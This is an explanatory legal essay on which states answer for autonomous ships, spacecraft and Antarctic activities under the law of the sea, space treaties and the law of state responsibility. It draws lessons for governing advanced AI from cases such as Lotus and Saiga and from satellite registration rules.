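# Who answers for autonomous systems in space, on the high seas and in Antarctica, and what that offers for governing advanced AI

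## What it means for no authority to be able to intervene

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Some of these systems work in outer space or on the high seas, where no state has recognised sovereignty, or in Antarctica, where several states claim territory but have agreed to set the dispute aside. Officials can rarely reach these places quickly, and they may have no right to act when they get there. But states have spent decades writing treaties on who answers for the ships, spacecraft and expeditions they send there, and that experience is of some use for governing advanced AI.

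An uncrewed container ship might be crossing the middle of the Atlantic, supervised by satellite from a remote operations centre ashore, when the link fails. The engines keep running, and the ship holds its course towards a busy shipping lane.

Suppose an autonomous cargo ship is not receiving orders. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code keeps the master responsible overall for the ship at all times, even from ashore. The master may therefore still give orders, even though the ship does not receive them. The code also has sections on fallback states and contingency plans, and a well-designed ship would probably slow down or stop, but this example assumes one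 that does not.

A passing foreign warship might be able to disable an autonomous ship with a broken antenna. But on the high seas, a ship is subject only to the jurisdiction of its flag state, the state whose nationality it has, with few exceptions. Those exceptions concern things like piracy and slave trading, and don't cover a broken antenna. The flag state's patrol vessels may be days away. If the ship then hits a fishing boat, the boat's owner will claim against the shipowner. Collision claims ordinarily depend on fault, which is hard to attribute when software was steering. The flag state is not liable merely because the ship flew its flag.

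### Autonomy and absence of crew

This ship has no crew, but that alone does not make it autonomous. Autonomy depends on how operational decisions are made. Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, complain that writers often use "uncrewed" and "autonomous" interchangeably. In 2018 IMO began a scoping exercise to review which existing shipping rules could apply to autonomous ships, and for that purpose it sorted the ships into four degrees of autonomy.

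| Degree | Who or what runs the ship | People on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with automated processes and decision support | Yes |
| Two | People at another location | Yes |
| Three | People at another location | No |
| Four | The ship's own operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions | The definition leaves this open |

IMO described the degrees as non-hierarchical and noted that one ship might operate at several of them during a single voyage. A degree-three ship can have less autonomy than a degree-one ship. It may have none if a person ashore makes every steering decision. On a degree-one ship, according to the fuller wording in IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, certain operations can run unsupervised while seafarers stand ready to take control.

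Losing the remote-control link is mostly a nuisance on a ship with a crew, because someone on board can take over. A degree-three ship is remotely controlled and has no crew, so if it loses the link, it either drifts or falls back on whatever behaviour its builders programmed. If that behaviour includes choosing a course and avoiding traffic, the ship becomes autonomous in mid-ocean without anyone deciding at that moment that it should.

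### Three obstacles to intervention

Sometimes the obstacle is physical, because the machine is too far away or signals arrive late or not at all. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer around rocks without waiting for instructions, and an operator sees any mistake minutes after it happens. A treaty cannot shorten that delay, but operators can prepare for delayed or lost contact, for example by adding a second link, limiting what the machine may do unsupervised, or programming it to enter a safe state when contact ends.

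Another obstacle is that no state has sovereignty over the area. An official may be next to the machine and able to stop it, but have no right to do so. States can remedy this by agreeing to assign the machine to one of them or to let the others act in specified emergencies.

It may also be that nobody knows who an AI agent's principal is, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An agent can keep operating after its principal has vanished, or without ever having had an identifiable one. This can happen even where authorities have easy access to the servers. Police might be able to unplug servers in a capital city within an hour and still not know whom to charge or where else copies were running. The remedy has to come early, through registers, licences and records of who deployed what.

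These obstacles can occur together. The container ship already presents the first two, and it would present the third if its owner turned out to be a dissolved shell company. Solving one leaves the others in place. A better antenna would not entitle a foreign navy to board, and permission to board would not produce anyone to sue. A similar combination arose in the nineteenth century, when the Dutch authorities in the East Indies arrested the captain of a whaler, the *Costa Rica Packet*, over goods taken from a small boat adrift at sea with neither flag nor crew. An arbitrator found against the Netherlands, and international judges later remarked that the missing flag and crew had certainly influenced the outcome.

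### Making law and enforcing it

Those judges were deciding the *Lotus* case of 1927, the classic authority on how far a state's power extends beyond its borders. Lawyers divide that power into jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce. The first is a state's power to make its law apply to a person, thing or event. The second is its power to compel obedience by physical or official acts such as boarding, arrest or seizure.

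On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and prosecuted him and the Turkish captain for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting it to try a foreigner for something done aboard a French vessel. Turkey replied that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split evenly, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

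The Court first addressed enforcement, holding that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Within its own territory, however, a state had "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and open its courts to events abroad, subject to particular prohibitions. The Court dealt with the power to legislate and the power to try cases together, though many lawyers now treat the second as a separate kind of jurisdiction. The judges then likened a ship on the high seas to the territory of its flag state. By that analogy, the negligence had occurred in France and the deaths in Turkey, so either country could prosecute.

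They were equally firm that a warship at the scene could not lawfully have sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel, even to take evidence. Turkish law applied to Lieutenant Demons in mid-ocean, but Turkish police could arrest him only once he was in port.

An uncrewed ship removes half of that opportunity. The vessel may still call at a port where officials can detain it, but the person who commanded it is in another country, and foreign police who went there uninvited would be doing what the Court ruled out. Stępień and Rivera León argue that maritime law enforcement has always presumed what they call physicality, the presence of seafarers who can answer a hail, stop the engines and, if necessary, go to jail. They suggest treating operators ashore as if they were present, backed by extradition agreements, but concede that enforcement against people so far away may often remain impossible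 in practice.

The *Lotus* judgment has had critics from the start. Judge Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, objected to the idea that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established custom". States also reversed the result for collisions. Under Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), only the flag state or the accused person's own state may bring criminal proceedings against a master or crew member after a collision on the high seas. The distinction between applying a law and enforcing it has survived both. A government therefore need not wait for a treaty before it legislates for machines beyond its borders. Other governments are equally free to legislate, so several may end up claiming jurisdiction over the same machine while none can seize it.

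### When a state must answer, and when it must pay

Jurisdiction concerns what a state may do. Responsibility and liability, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech, are separate ideas that determine what the state owes when something goes wrong.

The standard text on state responsibility is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts rely on much of it as a statement of general law, although it is not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state is responsible when an act or omission counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

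Liability is the duty to pay for damage, and it may exist even where nobody broke a rule. The International Law Commission left such duties outside its articles, but it accepted that a state may have to compensate for the effects of lawful conduct, in which case the only wrong would be refusing to pay. The best-known example is in space law. Pedrazzi (2008) explains in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* that liability for harm a space object causes on the ground is absolute, so the victim has to prove damage and cause but not fault. Pedrazzi sees this as a fair way to share the cost of a useful but dangerous activity, though not all writers agree.

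Most of the difficulty with autonomous machines is in deciding whose conduct their actions are. The clearest case is Article 4, under which the conduct of any state organ, from a ministry to a local police force, is the conduct of the state. A machine is not an organ, but Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that this matters little when an organ deploys the machine. If a military command releases an autonomous cyber weapon, the decision to release it is an act of the state, whatever the software does afterwards. The same reasoning would cover a navy's uncrewed patrol boat. It would still apply if members of the navy disobeyed orders, because under Article 7 an organ's conduct in its official capacity is the state's conduct even when the organ exceeds its authority or ignores instructions.

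Article 8 also attributes to a state the conduct of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The threshold is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat everything done by the contras, rebels whom the United States financed and supplied in Nicaragua, as American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the violations took place. State ownership alone is not enough either, so the conduct of a state-owned shipping company is not ordinarily attributed to the state.

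According to the commentary on Article 8, conduct that was only incidental to an operation and escaped the state's control is not attributed to the state. But when people act under a state's effective control, their conduct is still attributed to it even if they disregard a particular instruction. The International Law Commission had human agents in mind. If a contractor's survey drone left its assigned route, either principle could apply. A tribunal would probably look at how closely the state was running that operation, and it would have little precedent to go on.

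A state can also become responsible for conduct after it has happened. Article 11 applies where the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". When militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, their act was not at first attributable to Iran. The occupation became an act of the Iranian state once the authorities endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Approval alone would not have been enough. By extension, a government that found a stray machine and kept it running for its own purposes would come much closer to meeting Article 11 than one that only welcomed the results.

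Outside these and a few rarer cases, international law does not attribute private conduct to a state. The International Law Commission gives two reasons for not making states answer for everything their citizens and companies do: to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and to respect the independence of people who act on their own account. Before attributing an act to a state, a claimant must also establish with reasonable certainty who acted and how they were connected with that state. A claim about an AI agent with no known principal may fail at this first step.

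The duty of due diligence partly fills this gap. It requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that none occurs. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the border with Albania. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded that a state answers for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice. The killing itself remained a private act. Iran's responsibility for the first days of the embassy seizure similarly rested on its failure to protect the building.

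The flag state's responsibility for the runaway container ship would depend on whether it had inspected the vessel, insisted on a backup link and reacted promptly to news of the failure. If it had done all that could reasonably be expected, it would owe nothing under this heading, however great the damage. The obligation to take care must itself come from a treaty or from custom, because the 2001 articles create none. It is also hard to say what is reasonable for a ship that steers itself. Pedrazzi notes a comparable problem in orbit, where the absence of clear standards of diligence makes fault hard to judge. The new shipping code may come to serve as a standard, but on IMO's timetable a binding version will not enter into force until 2032.

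### The three areas and their basic rules

The main treaty for the high seas is the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994. It puts a ship's flag state in charge, with almost exclusive jurisdiction over the ship and a duty to exercise that jurisdiction effectively.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains no comparable single answer, because its parties disagree about who owns Antarctica. Seven states claim parts of the continent, many others recognise none of the claims, and the treaty leaves these positions unchanged. In practice, each government regulates its own expeditions and, for the most part, its own nationals.

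Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may claim any part of outer space, and the state that has registered a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it there. The treaty also departs from the ordinary rule on private conduct. Pedrazzi writes that, on the prevailing reading, a private company's activities in space automatically count as those of its national state. A government whose company lost control of a satellite therefore could not escape responsibility for a resulting breach simply by showing that it had supervised the company carefully.

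## Identifying the state that answers for a spacecraft

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state answers for its private companies in space. Applying this rule to a particular satellite requires identifying the state whose national activity it is, the state that must authorise and supervise it, the states that launched it and the state that registered it. These are all the same state when a government builds, launches and runs its own satellite, but they can be several different states when the satellite is commercial.

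Suppose a manufacturer in state A builds a communications satellite for a company in state B. The company buys a launch from a spaceport in C, and B enters the satellite in its national register. The company later sells the satellite, still in orbit, to a company in D, which runs it from a control centre there. Software from a developer in E controls when the satellite fires its thrusters to avoid other objects. The software steers it into the path of a weather satellite belonging to a sixth country. That country's foreign ministry must then work out which government to contact.

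### Whose national activity is it?

The first sentence of Article VI provides that states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out, and must ensure that those activities conform to the treaty. The second sentence requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities.

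On the usual reading of Article VI, the sixth country must show that running the satellite was a national activity of D and identify an obligation that the manoeuvre breached. It need not show that D directed the manoeuvre or neglected a duty of its own.

The treaty does not define "national activities". As von der Dunk explains in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, lawyers generally take the phrase to cover what a state's citizens and companies do in space and what anyone does there from the state's territory. It arguably also covers activities involving ships, aircraft or space objects on the state's register. Several states may therefore be responsible for the same activity. The phrase also has to cover people who operate spacecraft from the ground. Von der Dunk argues that when a technician in a control room switches a satellite's broadcasting frequency, the effect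 in orbit has to count as part of the activity.

When software makes the decision, there may be no technician involved. In the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group of space lawyers suggested looking at the activity that the software supports. If running a satellite is a national activity, so is running its collision-avoidance system. D could not disown the manoeuvre merely because no employee of the company chose it. This reading is untested, however. In *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, Massingham and Stephens found no state practice on how, or whether, to attribute a space object's autonomous act.

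In the example, running the satellite was B's national activity until the sale and has been D's since, because the company now running it and the control centre are both in D. C answers for how its launch company conducted the launch. A most likely answers for none of this, because its manufacturer worked on the ground and finished before the satellite flew. However, the treaty leaves open whether work on the Earth's surface can be a national activity in outer space.

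### Does Article VI cover every private act?

Not everyone accepts the usual reading. *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), by law professor Jack Wright Nelson in Völkerrechtsblog, compares it with its main rival and traces the wording to a Soviet draft. The Soviet Union had originally wanted to keep private companies out of space altogether. American negotiators had no comparable clause in their own draft and accepted the Soviet one after a small change of wording. Two Soviet jurists, Zhukov and Kolosov, later explained the reasoning behind it. A country's decision to let companies operate in space was its internal affair, but other governments would deal with the state and not with businessmen.

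Bin Cheng, the jurist most closely associated with the usual reading, pointed to the structure of Article VI's first sentence. Treaties often oblige states to ensure that private parties comply, which normally requires only due diligence. In Article VI, states accept that duty and also responsibility for the activities themselves. Cheng argued that the reference to non-governmental entities would be superfluous if "national activities" meant only conduct that general law already attributes to a state.

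Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, argued in 2010 that "national activities" in Article VI means activities of the nation. Article II of the same treaty bans "national appropriation" of outer space, which lawyers often understand as a ban on states acquiring territory. Article IX mentions a state's nationals separately, so the drafters had a term for private parties that they could have used in Article VI. Steven Bartz adds that within Article VI, "national" appears only in the first sentence. On this view, a state is responsible for its own activities, including those it effectively runs through others, while its duty towards purely private activities is to license and supervise them.

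Cheng's point about superfluous words is weaker than it looks, because there was no agreed text on attribution in 1967 and writing the rule down had some use. A stronger objection to the narrower reading is that it would exclude purely private missions from the duty to make activities conform to the treaty, since that duty also applies only to "national activities". Commercial providers now account for about 70 per cent of launches. The usual reading also fits better with state practice.

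Nelson thinks the two readings will mostly produce the same results. A state cannot lawfully license a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, and a state that misses a violation will be accused of failing to supervise. If a government let an arms manufacturer test weapons on the Moon, it might well be responsible under either reading.

That example involves a government that was complicit or careless. Suppose instead that D had inspected the collision-avoidance software, insisted on tests and monitored the satellite closely, but the software still did something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. On the usual reading, D is still responsible if the manoeuvre breached the treaty, whereas on the narrower reading D did what Article VI required. Autonomous software makes such cases more likely, so the choice between the readings matters more here than for weapons on the Moon.

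Massingham and Stephens point out that, on the usual reading, Article VI sets a much lower threshold for attributing a private group's use of force to a state than the effective control required in the contras case. Taken literally, that threshold could make a programming error in a company's satellite a use of force by a government that neither intended it nor knew about it. They see some room to exclude mistakes from the law of armed conflict, but admit that it is unclear what would count as a mistake. It might be hard to plead mistake if the satellite's owners had launched it without any failsafe.

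The choice could also affect how space law develops. If a company's missions count as the state's, the company may help create customary law by publicly asserting a legal right and acting on it while its government stays silent. Völkerrechtsblog credits this point to the scholar M.J. Durkee, who calls the process "attributed lawmaking".

### Which state must authorise and supervise it?

The treaty does not define "the appropriate State Party" either. According to the International Institute of Space Law, most writers think it is at least the state with jurisdiction over the space object. Before the sale, that was clearly B, where both the owner and the satellite were registered.

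On the majority view, B still answers for the satellite after the sale, because the satellite remains on B's register. B's officials cannot inspect a control centre in D, fine its owner or withdraw a licence that D issued. D can do all three, and the company is one of its nationals, so reading Article VI as leaving D without a duty to supervise would make little sense. It would be safer for D to license the company before the sale is completed, and for B to keep asking questions while the satellite is on its register.

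States usually authorise space activities by granting licences with conditions on the safe use of technology. The treaty's drafters assumed that governments would know more about spaceflight than any company they supervised. Von der Dunk doubts that this is still true, since large private operators, especially in the United States, can now hire many of the best people in the field. A regulator in D might therefore approve collision-avoidance software that it has no staff to evaluate.

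### Which states launched it?

A launching state is one that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The status matters mainly because launching states must pay compensation for damage the object causes. It does not depend on who owns or operates the object afterwards.

C is a launching state because the rocket took off from its territory. Launches at sea are harder to attribute to a state, because the vessel's flag and the nationalities of its owner and launch crew may all differ.

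B's position depends on the word "procures", which has no agreed definition. Some writers apply it to a state that finances, requests or benefits from a launch, while others apply it to a state whose nationals order or pay for one. During negotiations on the 1972 Liability Convention, the United States proposed covering any state that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch. Japan took this to mean that the state must take part in a substantial portion of the project and share in the decision to launch, through agreement or consultation with the launching state. On Japan's reading, making the satellite, or giving technical help with making it, would not be enough by itself. This is good evidence for leaving A out, though it is one delegation's view of a draft.

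Read strictly, Japan's test might also exclude B, because a company, not the government, ordered the launch. But states generally don't act on that distinction, so B is a launching state too. In November 2025 Britain registered two connectivity satellites, MP09 and MP10, which a British company owns or operates. A SpaceX rocket had launched them from Cape Canaveral in Florida that July. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration* (2025) nevertheless lists them as space objects "launched by the United Kingdom". France takes the same approach when it hosts the launch of a foreign satellite. According to a French submission to the United Nations, the launch contract provides for registration by the state with jurisdiction over whoever arranged the launch.

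The developer's state would not ordinarily qualify as a launching state. But the International Institute of Space Law's group asked whether a state might procure a launch by using AI that took over launch procedures, possibly even ordering the launch. The group left the question open and advised governments to legislate.

### Which state registered it?

The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to enter the satellite in its own register and send basic details to the United Nations, including the date and place of launch and the orbit. Only one state may register each object, so if there are several launching states, they must agree on which one will do it. B and C agreed on B, the usual choice when the customer comes from one country and the rocket from another.

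Registration also gives B jurisdiction and control over the spacecraft and any crew under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. B's law can therefore apply on board, much as a flag state's law applies on a ship.

That authority is less useful than it sounds for a satellite without a crew. Von der Dunk observes that states can deal with uncrewed missions much more effectively by regulating the operators on their own soil. B can make law for the satellite, but the people who can command it are in D, where B's police have no power to act.

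### What the sale changes

The treaties do not prevent a company from selling a satellite in orbit. UNOOSA, the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, has published slides that distinguish sales within the state of registry, sales to another launching state and sales to a state that took no part in the launch. A sale to a buyer in C would cause few difficulties, because C is already a launching state and could take over the registration by agreement with B.

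D is in a worse position because a state can be a launching state only through its part in the launch, which took place three years ago. D did not carry out or arrange the launch, or provide the territory or facility for it, so it cannot become a launching state now. Only a launching state can be the state of registry, so D cannot register the satellite under the Convention. There is also no express provision for transferring a registration from one state to another during a satellite's life, as the law firm CMS's *One of the Issues of Commercial Significance* notes. B and C remain launching states permanently.

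The position after the sale is therefore as follows.

| State | Connection with the satellite | National activity? | Appropriate state? | Launching state? | State of registry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Manufacturer | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| B | First owner | Only until the sale | Arguably still, through its register | Yes | Yes |
| C | Launch site | The launch only | For the launch only | Yes | No |
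| D | Present owner and operator | Yes | Yes, on the better view | No, unless its company helped to arrange the launch | No |
| E | Software developer | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |

The sixth country's foreign ministry should complain to D about the manoeuvre. If it wants compensation under the Liability Convention, it has to claim from B or C, neither of which had any say in what the satellite did that night.

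Matters would be less clear if the company in D had ordered the satellite before launch, for delivery in orbit. New Skies, a Dutch company, received two satellites this way, NSS-6 and NSS-7. UNOOSA's online index at first marked them as belonging to the Netherlands. The Dutch government objected in a note to the United Nations, stating that people outside its jurisdiction and control had launched and positioned the satellites, and that it had no duty to supply registration details. But a customer who orders a satellite for delivery in orbit arguably "procures" its launch, because the order brings the launch about. If the Dutch view were right, a buyer could keep its state from counting as a launching state by having the seller arrange the launch.

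That argument is weaker when ownership changes long after launch. The Netherlands told the United Nations that another New Skies satellite, NSS-5, was launched from French Guiana in September 1997 and legally transferred in November 2004.

Sweden took a different course from the Netherlands. A Swedish company bought the British satellite Marcopolo-1 in orbit in 1996 and renamed it Sirius-1. Sweden registered it in 1999, and Britain moved its own entry to a supplementary register. These changes brought the registers into line with the satellite's ownership, but Sweden did not meet the Convention's definition of a state of registry because it had not been a launching state.

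Lawyers disagree about whether this calls for a new treaty. Hermida (2003) argues that states can correct the Convention's apparent defects without amending it, by interpreting it in light of general international law. States can also divide responsibility by agreement. In April 2026 Luxembourg told the Legal Subcommittee of the UN's space committee that it had recently concluded an agreement with the United Kingdom defining each state's responsibility in a satellite transfer, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. B and D could do the same, with D promising to supervise the satellite and reimburse B for any claims. B would do well to insist on this before the sale, while it can still refuse consent. The agreement would not bind the sixth country, which could still claim against B.

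### The responsibility of the developer's state

So far E has been little more than the home of a supplier, but Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, argue that the wording of Article VI is open enough to cover the software developer's state. They think that state is generally in the best position to control and supervise how the software is made. They suspect that governments promoting AI industries have not noticed the responsibility they may be taking on.

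Stefan-Michael Wedenig gives the reasoning in more detail in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*. Wedenig says writers seem to agree that work on the ground counts as an activity in outer space if it is primarily and intentionally directed towards space. Writing specialised AI for spacecraft meets that test. The work is also "national" to E, because E has jurisdiction and control over the developer, and no other state can effectively authorise or supervise what the developer does. Wedenig concludes that E is responsible under Article VI and must license and monitor the developer.

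The practical part of the argument is the most persuasive. A regulator in D can test the finished software, but it may never see how the developer trained it or what changed in the latest update. E can order the developer to open its records. If nobody in E is responsible for checking them, perhaps nobody will.

The legal test, however, is too broad. Companies that make satellites, or solar panels for them, also direct their work primarily and intentionally towards space. If E is responsible for the thruster software, A should be responsible for the entire satellite, and almost nobody thinks that. The International Institute of Space Law's report sets out this objection, comparing AI to a propulsion system or a camera that someone else builds into a spacecraft. Wedenig could answer that software makes decisions and a camera does not, but the software makes those decisions in orbit, where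 D's company is running it.

The test may also cover too few states. Wedenig limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for problems of a similar kind, because spacecraft used no other kind at the time. If D's company adapted a general-purpose model to plan manoeuvres, the original developer would not have intended it for space, so by Wedenig's reasoning the developer's state would not be responsible. A state's responsibility would then depend on how a developer had described its product. Wedenig also acknowledges that engineers in several countries may work on the same software, which could make several states responsible.

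Wedenig's article also draws a broader conclusion than its argument supports when it makes the developer's state responsible for any issues arising from the use of the AI. If developing the software were a national activity of E, E would answer for the development, for instance if it let the developer ship something plainly unsafe. It would not follow that E answers for everything the software later does under someone else's command.

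The case against E is much stronger if the developer stays involved. If its engineers in E monitor the satellite, update its software and can change how it behaves in flight, they are close to operating it, and their work looks like a national activity of E on almost any definition. If the developer sold a finished product and had no further contact, E's position resembles A's. The contract between the developer and D's company may therefore matter more than where the code was written.

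### The working group and the UN space committee

The International Institute of Space Law's working group, which included Wedenig, considered a hypothetical communications satellite whose operator, AI developer, cloud server and data centre were all in different states. Its members disagreed about which state should authorise and supervise the satellite. One argued that the developer's state could be responsible, especially as it was likely to be the only one able to supervise maintenance and updates. Others preferred the state that deploys, controls and operates the satellite, and saw no reason to choose a state that merely provides servers. The group called for more research, and its report is not a formal position of the Institute.

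Most of the group's published arguments favour the operator's state. That is the more workable starting point, because the sixth country then knows whom to write to without first finding out who programmed the satellite. Starting there does not rule out a separate complaint against E over the developer's own conduct.

It is uncertain whether this will still work as AI takes over more decisions. Von der Dunk notes that space law has always treated technology as something people use, and has held those people or their states to account almost regardless of what the technology was. If software began to start and shape missions by itself, even concepts as simple as a national activity or a launching state might stop working.

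States have not taken up AI governance in space as a separate subject at the United Nations. The working group's report discusses creating a UN working group on it, but the schedule for the Legal Subcommittee's April 2026 session, in UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), listed working groups only on the five space treaties and on space resources. Transfers of ownership have received more attention. A study published by UNOOSA lists them, along with in-orbit servicing and debris removal, among the activities that registration must keep pace with. Luxembourg's statement announcing its agreement with Britain mentions AI only to express support for commercial projects that use it.

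## Identifying the state that answers for an uncrewed ship

A ship has one flag, and the state that granted it must supervise the ship. This is simpler than the arrangement for a satellite, whose operator, launch site and register can be in three different countries. But the rule applies only to ships, and some uncrewed craft may not count as ships.

### Is it a ship?

The Convention on the Law of the Sea, or UNCLOS, does not define a ship. In 1926 Lord Justice Scrutton, an English judge, suggested that one might recognise a ship on sight without being able to define it. *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* (Halog and Margat, 2025) uses mobility as a firmer criterion. Because the Convention has separate rules for installations fixed to the seabed, a ship must be able to move. It need not stay on the surface, because the Convention treats submarines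 as ships.

An arbitral tribunal made the same distinction in the case of the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged vessel whose crew tried to board a Russian oil rig. Russia originally charged them with piracy, which requires an attack on a ship, and the tribunal held that a fixed platform is not a ship.

This test does not require a crew, and most writers accept that autonomous vessels are ships. A two-metre underwater glider that spends months measuring water temperature is harder to classify than an uncrewed container ship, because treaties may differ on whether it is a ship. Under the international collision regulations, a vessel is any craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", and it is debatable whether a glider carrying only its own sensors transports anything. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, counts submersibles and even fixed platforms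 as ships. SOLAS, the main safety treaty, generally exempts ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, but an exempt craft may still be a ship for other purposes.

If the glider is not a ship, it has no nationality under the Convention. No state has exclusive jurisdiction over it, and no flag state has to inspect it or make sure that someone qualified is in charge. The Convention's limits on when a warship may board a foreign ship do not protect it either. It is still somebody's property, and the owner's home state can regulate the owner, but so can other states with some connection to the glider.

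This is a good practical reason to interpret "ship" broadly, but it does not solve every problem, because states may leave very small ships off their registers. Barnes (2015), in *Flag States*, notes that such vessels remain subject to flag-state jurisdiction in principle, but that this causes problems in practice. For example, a fishing crew that hauled up an unmarked glider might not know which state to contact.

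### Nationality, jurisdiction and control

The rules that connect a ship to a state are in Part VII of UNCLOS, which covers the high seas. Under Article 91, each state decides which ships may fly its flag, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. The article also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship.

Article 92 gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, with a few exceptions. A ship may sail under only one flag, and may not change it during a voyage unless its ownership or registration really changes. If it sails under two flags, using whichever is convenient, other states may treat it as having no nationality. A ship's buyer can move it to a new register, and the new flag state then takes over jurisdiction. This avoids the difficulties that follow the sale of a satellite in orbit.

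In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters". The state must have the ship surveyed before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards, and take measures on equipment, communications and collision avoidance. If the ship causes a serious accident on the high seas with foreign victims, the flag state must hold an inquiry.

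The ship must also be in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications, and have a crew "appropriate in qualification and numbers" for its type and equipment. The article does not require these people to be on board, though the drafters surely imagined them there. For a ship built without cabins, the appropriate number on board might be zero. The new code for autonomous ships likewise allows the master to be ashore.

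A flag state ordinarily controls a ship through the ship's master. The state can set the qualifications for the job, give the master legal duties and prosecute a master who ignores them. This becomes harder if the master works in an office in another country.

Under Article 94(6), a state with clear grounds to think that a flag state is not controlling a ship properly can report the facts to the flag state. The flag state must then investigate and, if appropriate, fix the problem. The article has no provision for a flag state that does neither.

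### Why the genuine link has little force

The genuine link was supposed to prevent states from lending their flags to ships they could not control. After the Second World War, shipowners re-registered many vessels in Panama, Liberia and Honduras, where taxes were lower and rules lighter. Trade unions objected that safety and working conditions would suffer. In 1956 the International Law Commission proposed that a genuine link should exist "for the purposes of recognition" of a ship's nationality by other states. This suggested that other governments could refuse to recognise a flag if the link was missing.

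A diplomatic conference in 1958 kept the link but deleted the words about recognition, and the 1982 Convention followed that version. Neither treaty defines the link. A 1986 convention, which has never entered into force, was meant to specify how far a flag state's nationals should take part in owning, crewing and managing its ships, but Barnes describes its conditions as discretionary and open-ended.

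The leading case is *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in 1999. Guinea had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that supplied fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which brought the case. Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator and so could not perform its duties as flag state.

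The Tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the genuine link was meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states a ground for challenging a registration. A state that found evidence of poor control could report it under Article 94(6), but could not refuse to recognise the flag. The Tribunal took the same approach in a 2014 case about another tanker, the *Virginia G*.

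Barnes writes that this approach "collapses the genuine link" into the duty of effective control, so a state that effectively controls a ship has a genuine link with it. A flag state that fails to control its ship breaches Article 94, but the ship keeps its nationality, and other states must still respect the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction.

The Tribunal's reading of the 1958 deletion is open to question. El Salvador proposed the deletion because it was worried about a state's sovereign right to register ships, and no other delegation commented in the final debate. There is also a precedent for going further, since in 1826 Britain authorised its navy to seize armed Greek merchant ships on the ground that the Greek authorities, however willing, could not control them. But when Barnes reviewed the cases in 2015, no tribunal had upheld a challenge based on the lack of a genuine link, so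 a lawyer advising a government today would have to treat *Saiga* as the law.

### Flags of convenience and false flags

A flag of convenience is the flag of a state that registers ships with which it has little real connection. More than 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet, by tonnage, now sails under such flags. Many of these registries are well run. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have good reputations despite limited domestic resources. A small state can hire private bodies called classification societies to survey ships, and it can strike substandard vessels off its register. An uncrewed ship with a flag of convenience may therefore be well supervised.

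The shadow fleet uses the same freedom to carry sanctioned oil, especially from Russia. It consists mostly of ageing tankers with opaque ownership. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) estimates its size at about 1,000 tankers, or 15 to 20 per cent of the world tanker fleet. Some sail under valid flags from registries that make few checks. Others fly false flags, which belong to states that never registered them. These ships have no nationality and therefore no flag state to answer for them, but foreign warships can board them more easily.

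IMO has identified 587 vessels flying false flags (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Windward, a maritime intelligence company, has found tankers using the flags of 23 countries that have no international ship registry. Several of these countries, including Botswana, Mali and Zambia, are landlocked. That alone does not prove fraud, because landlocked states may register ships, but these states have no international registry for the tankers to join.

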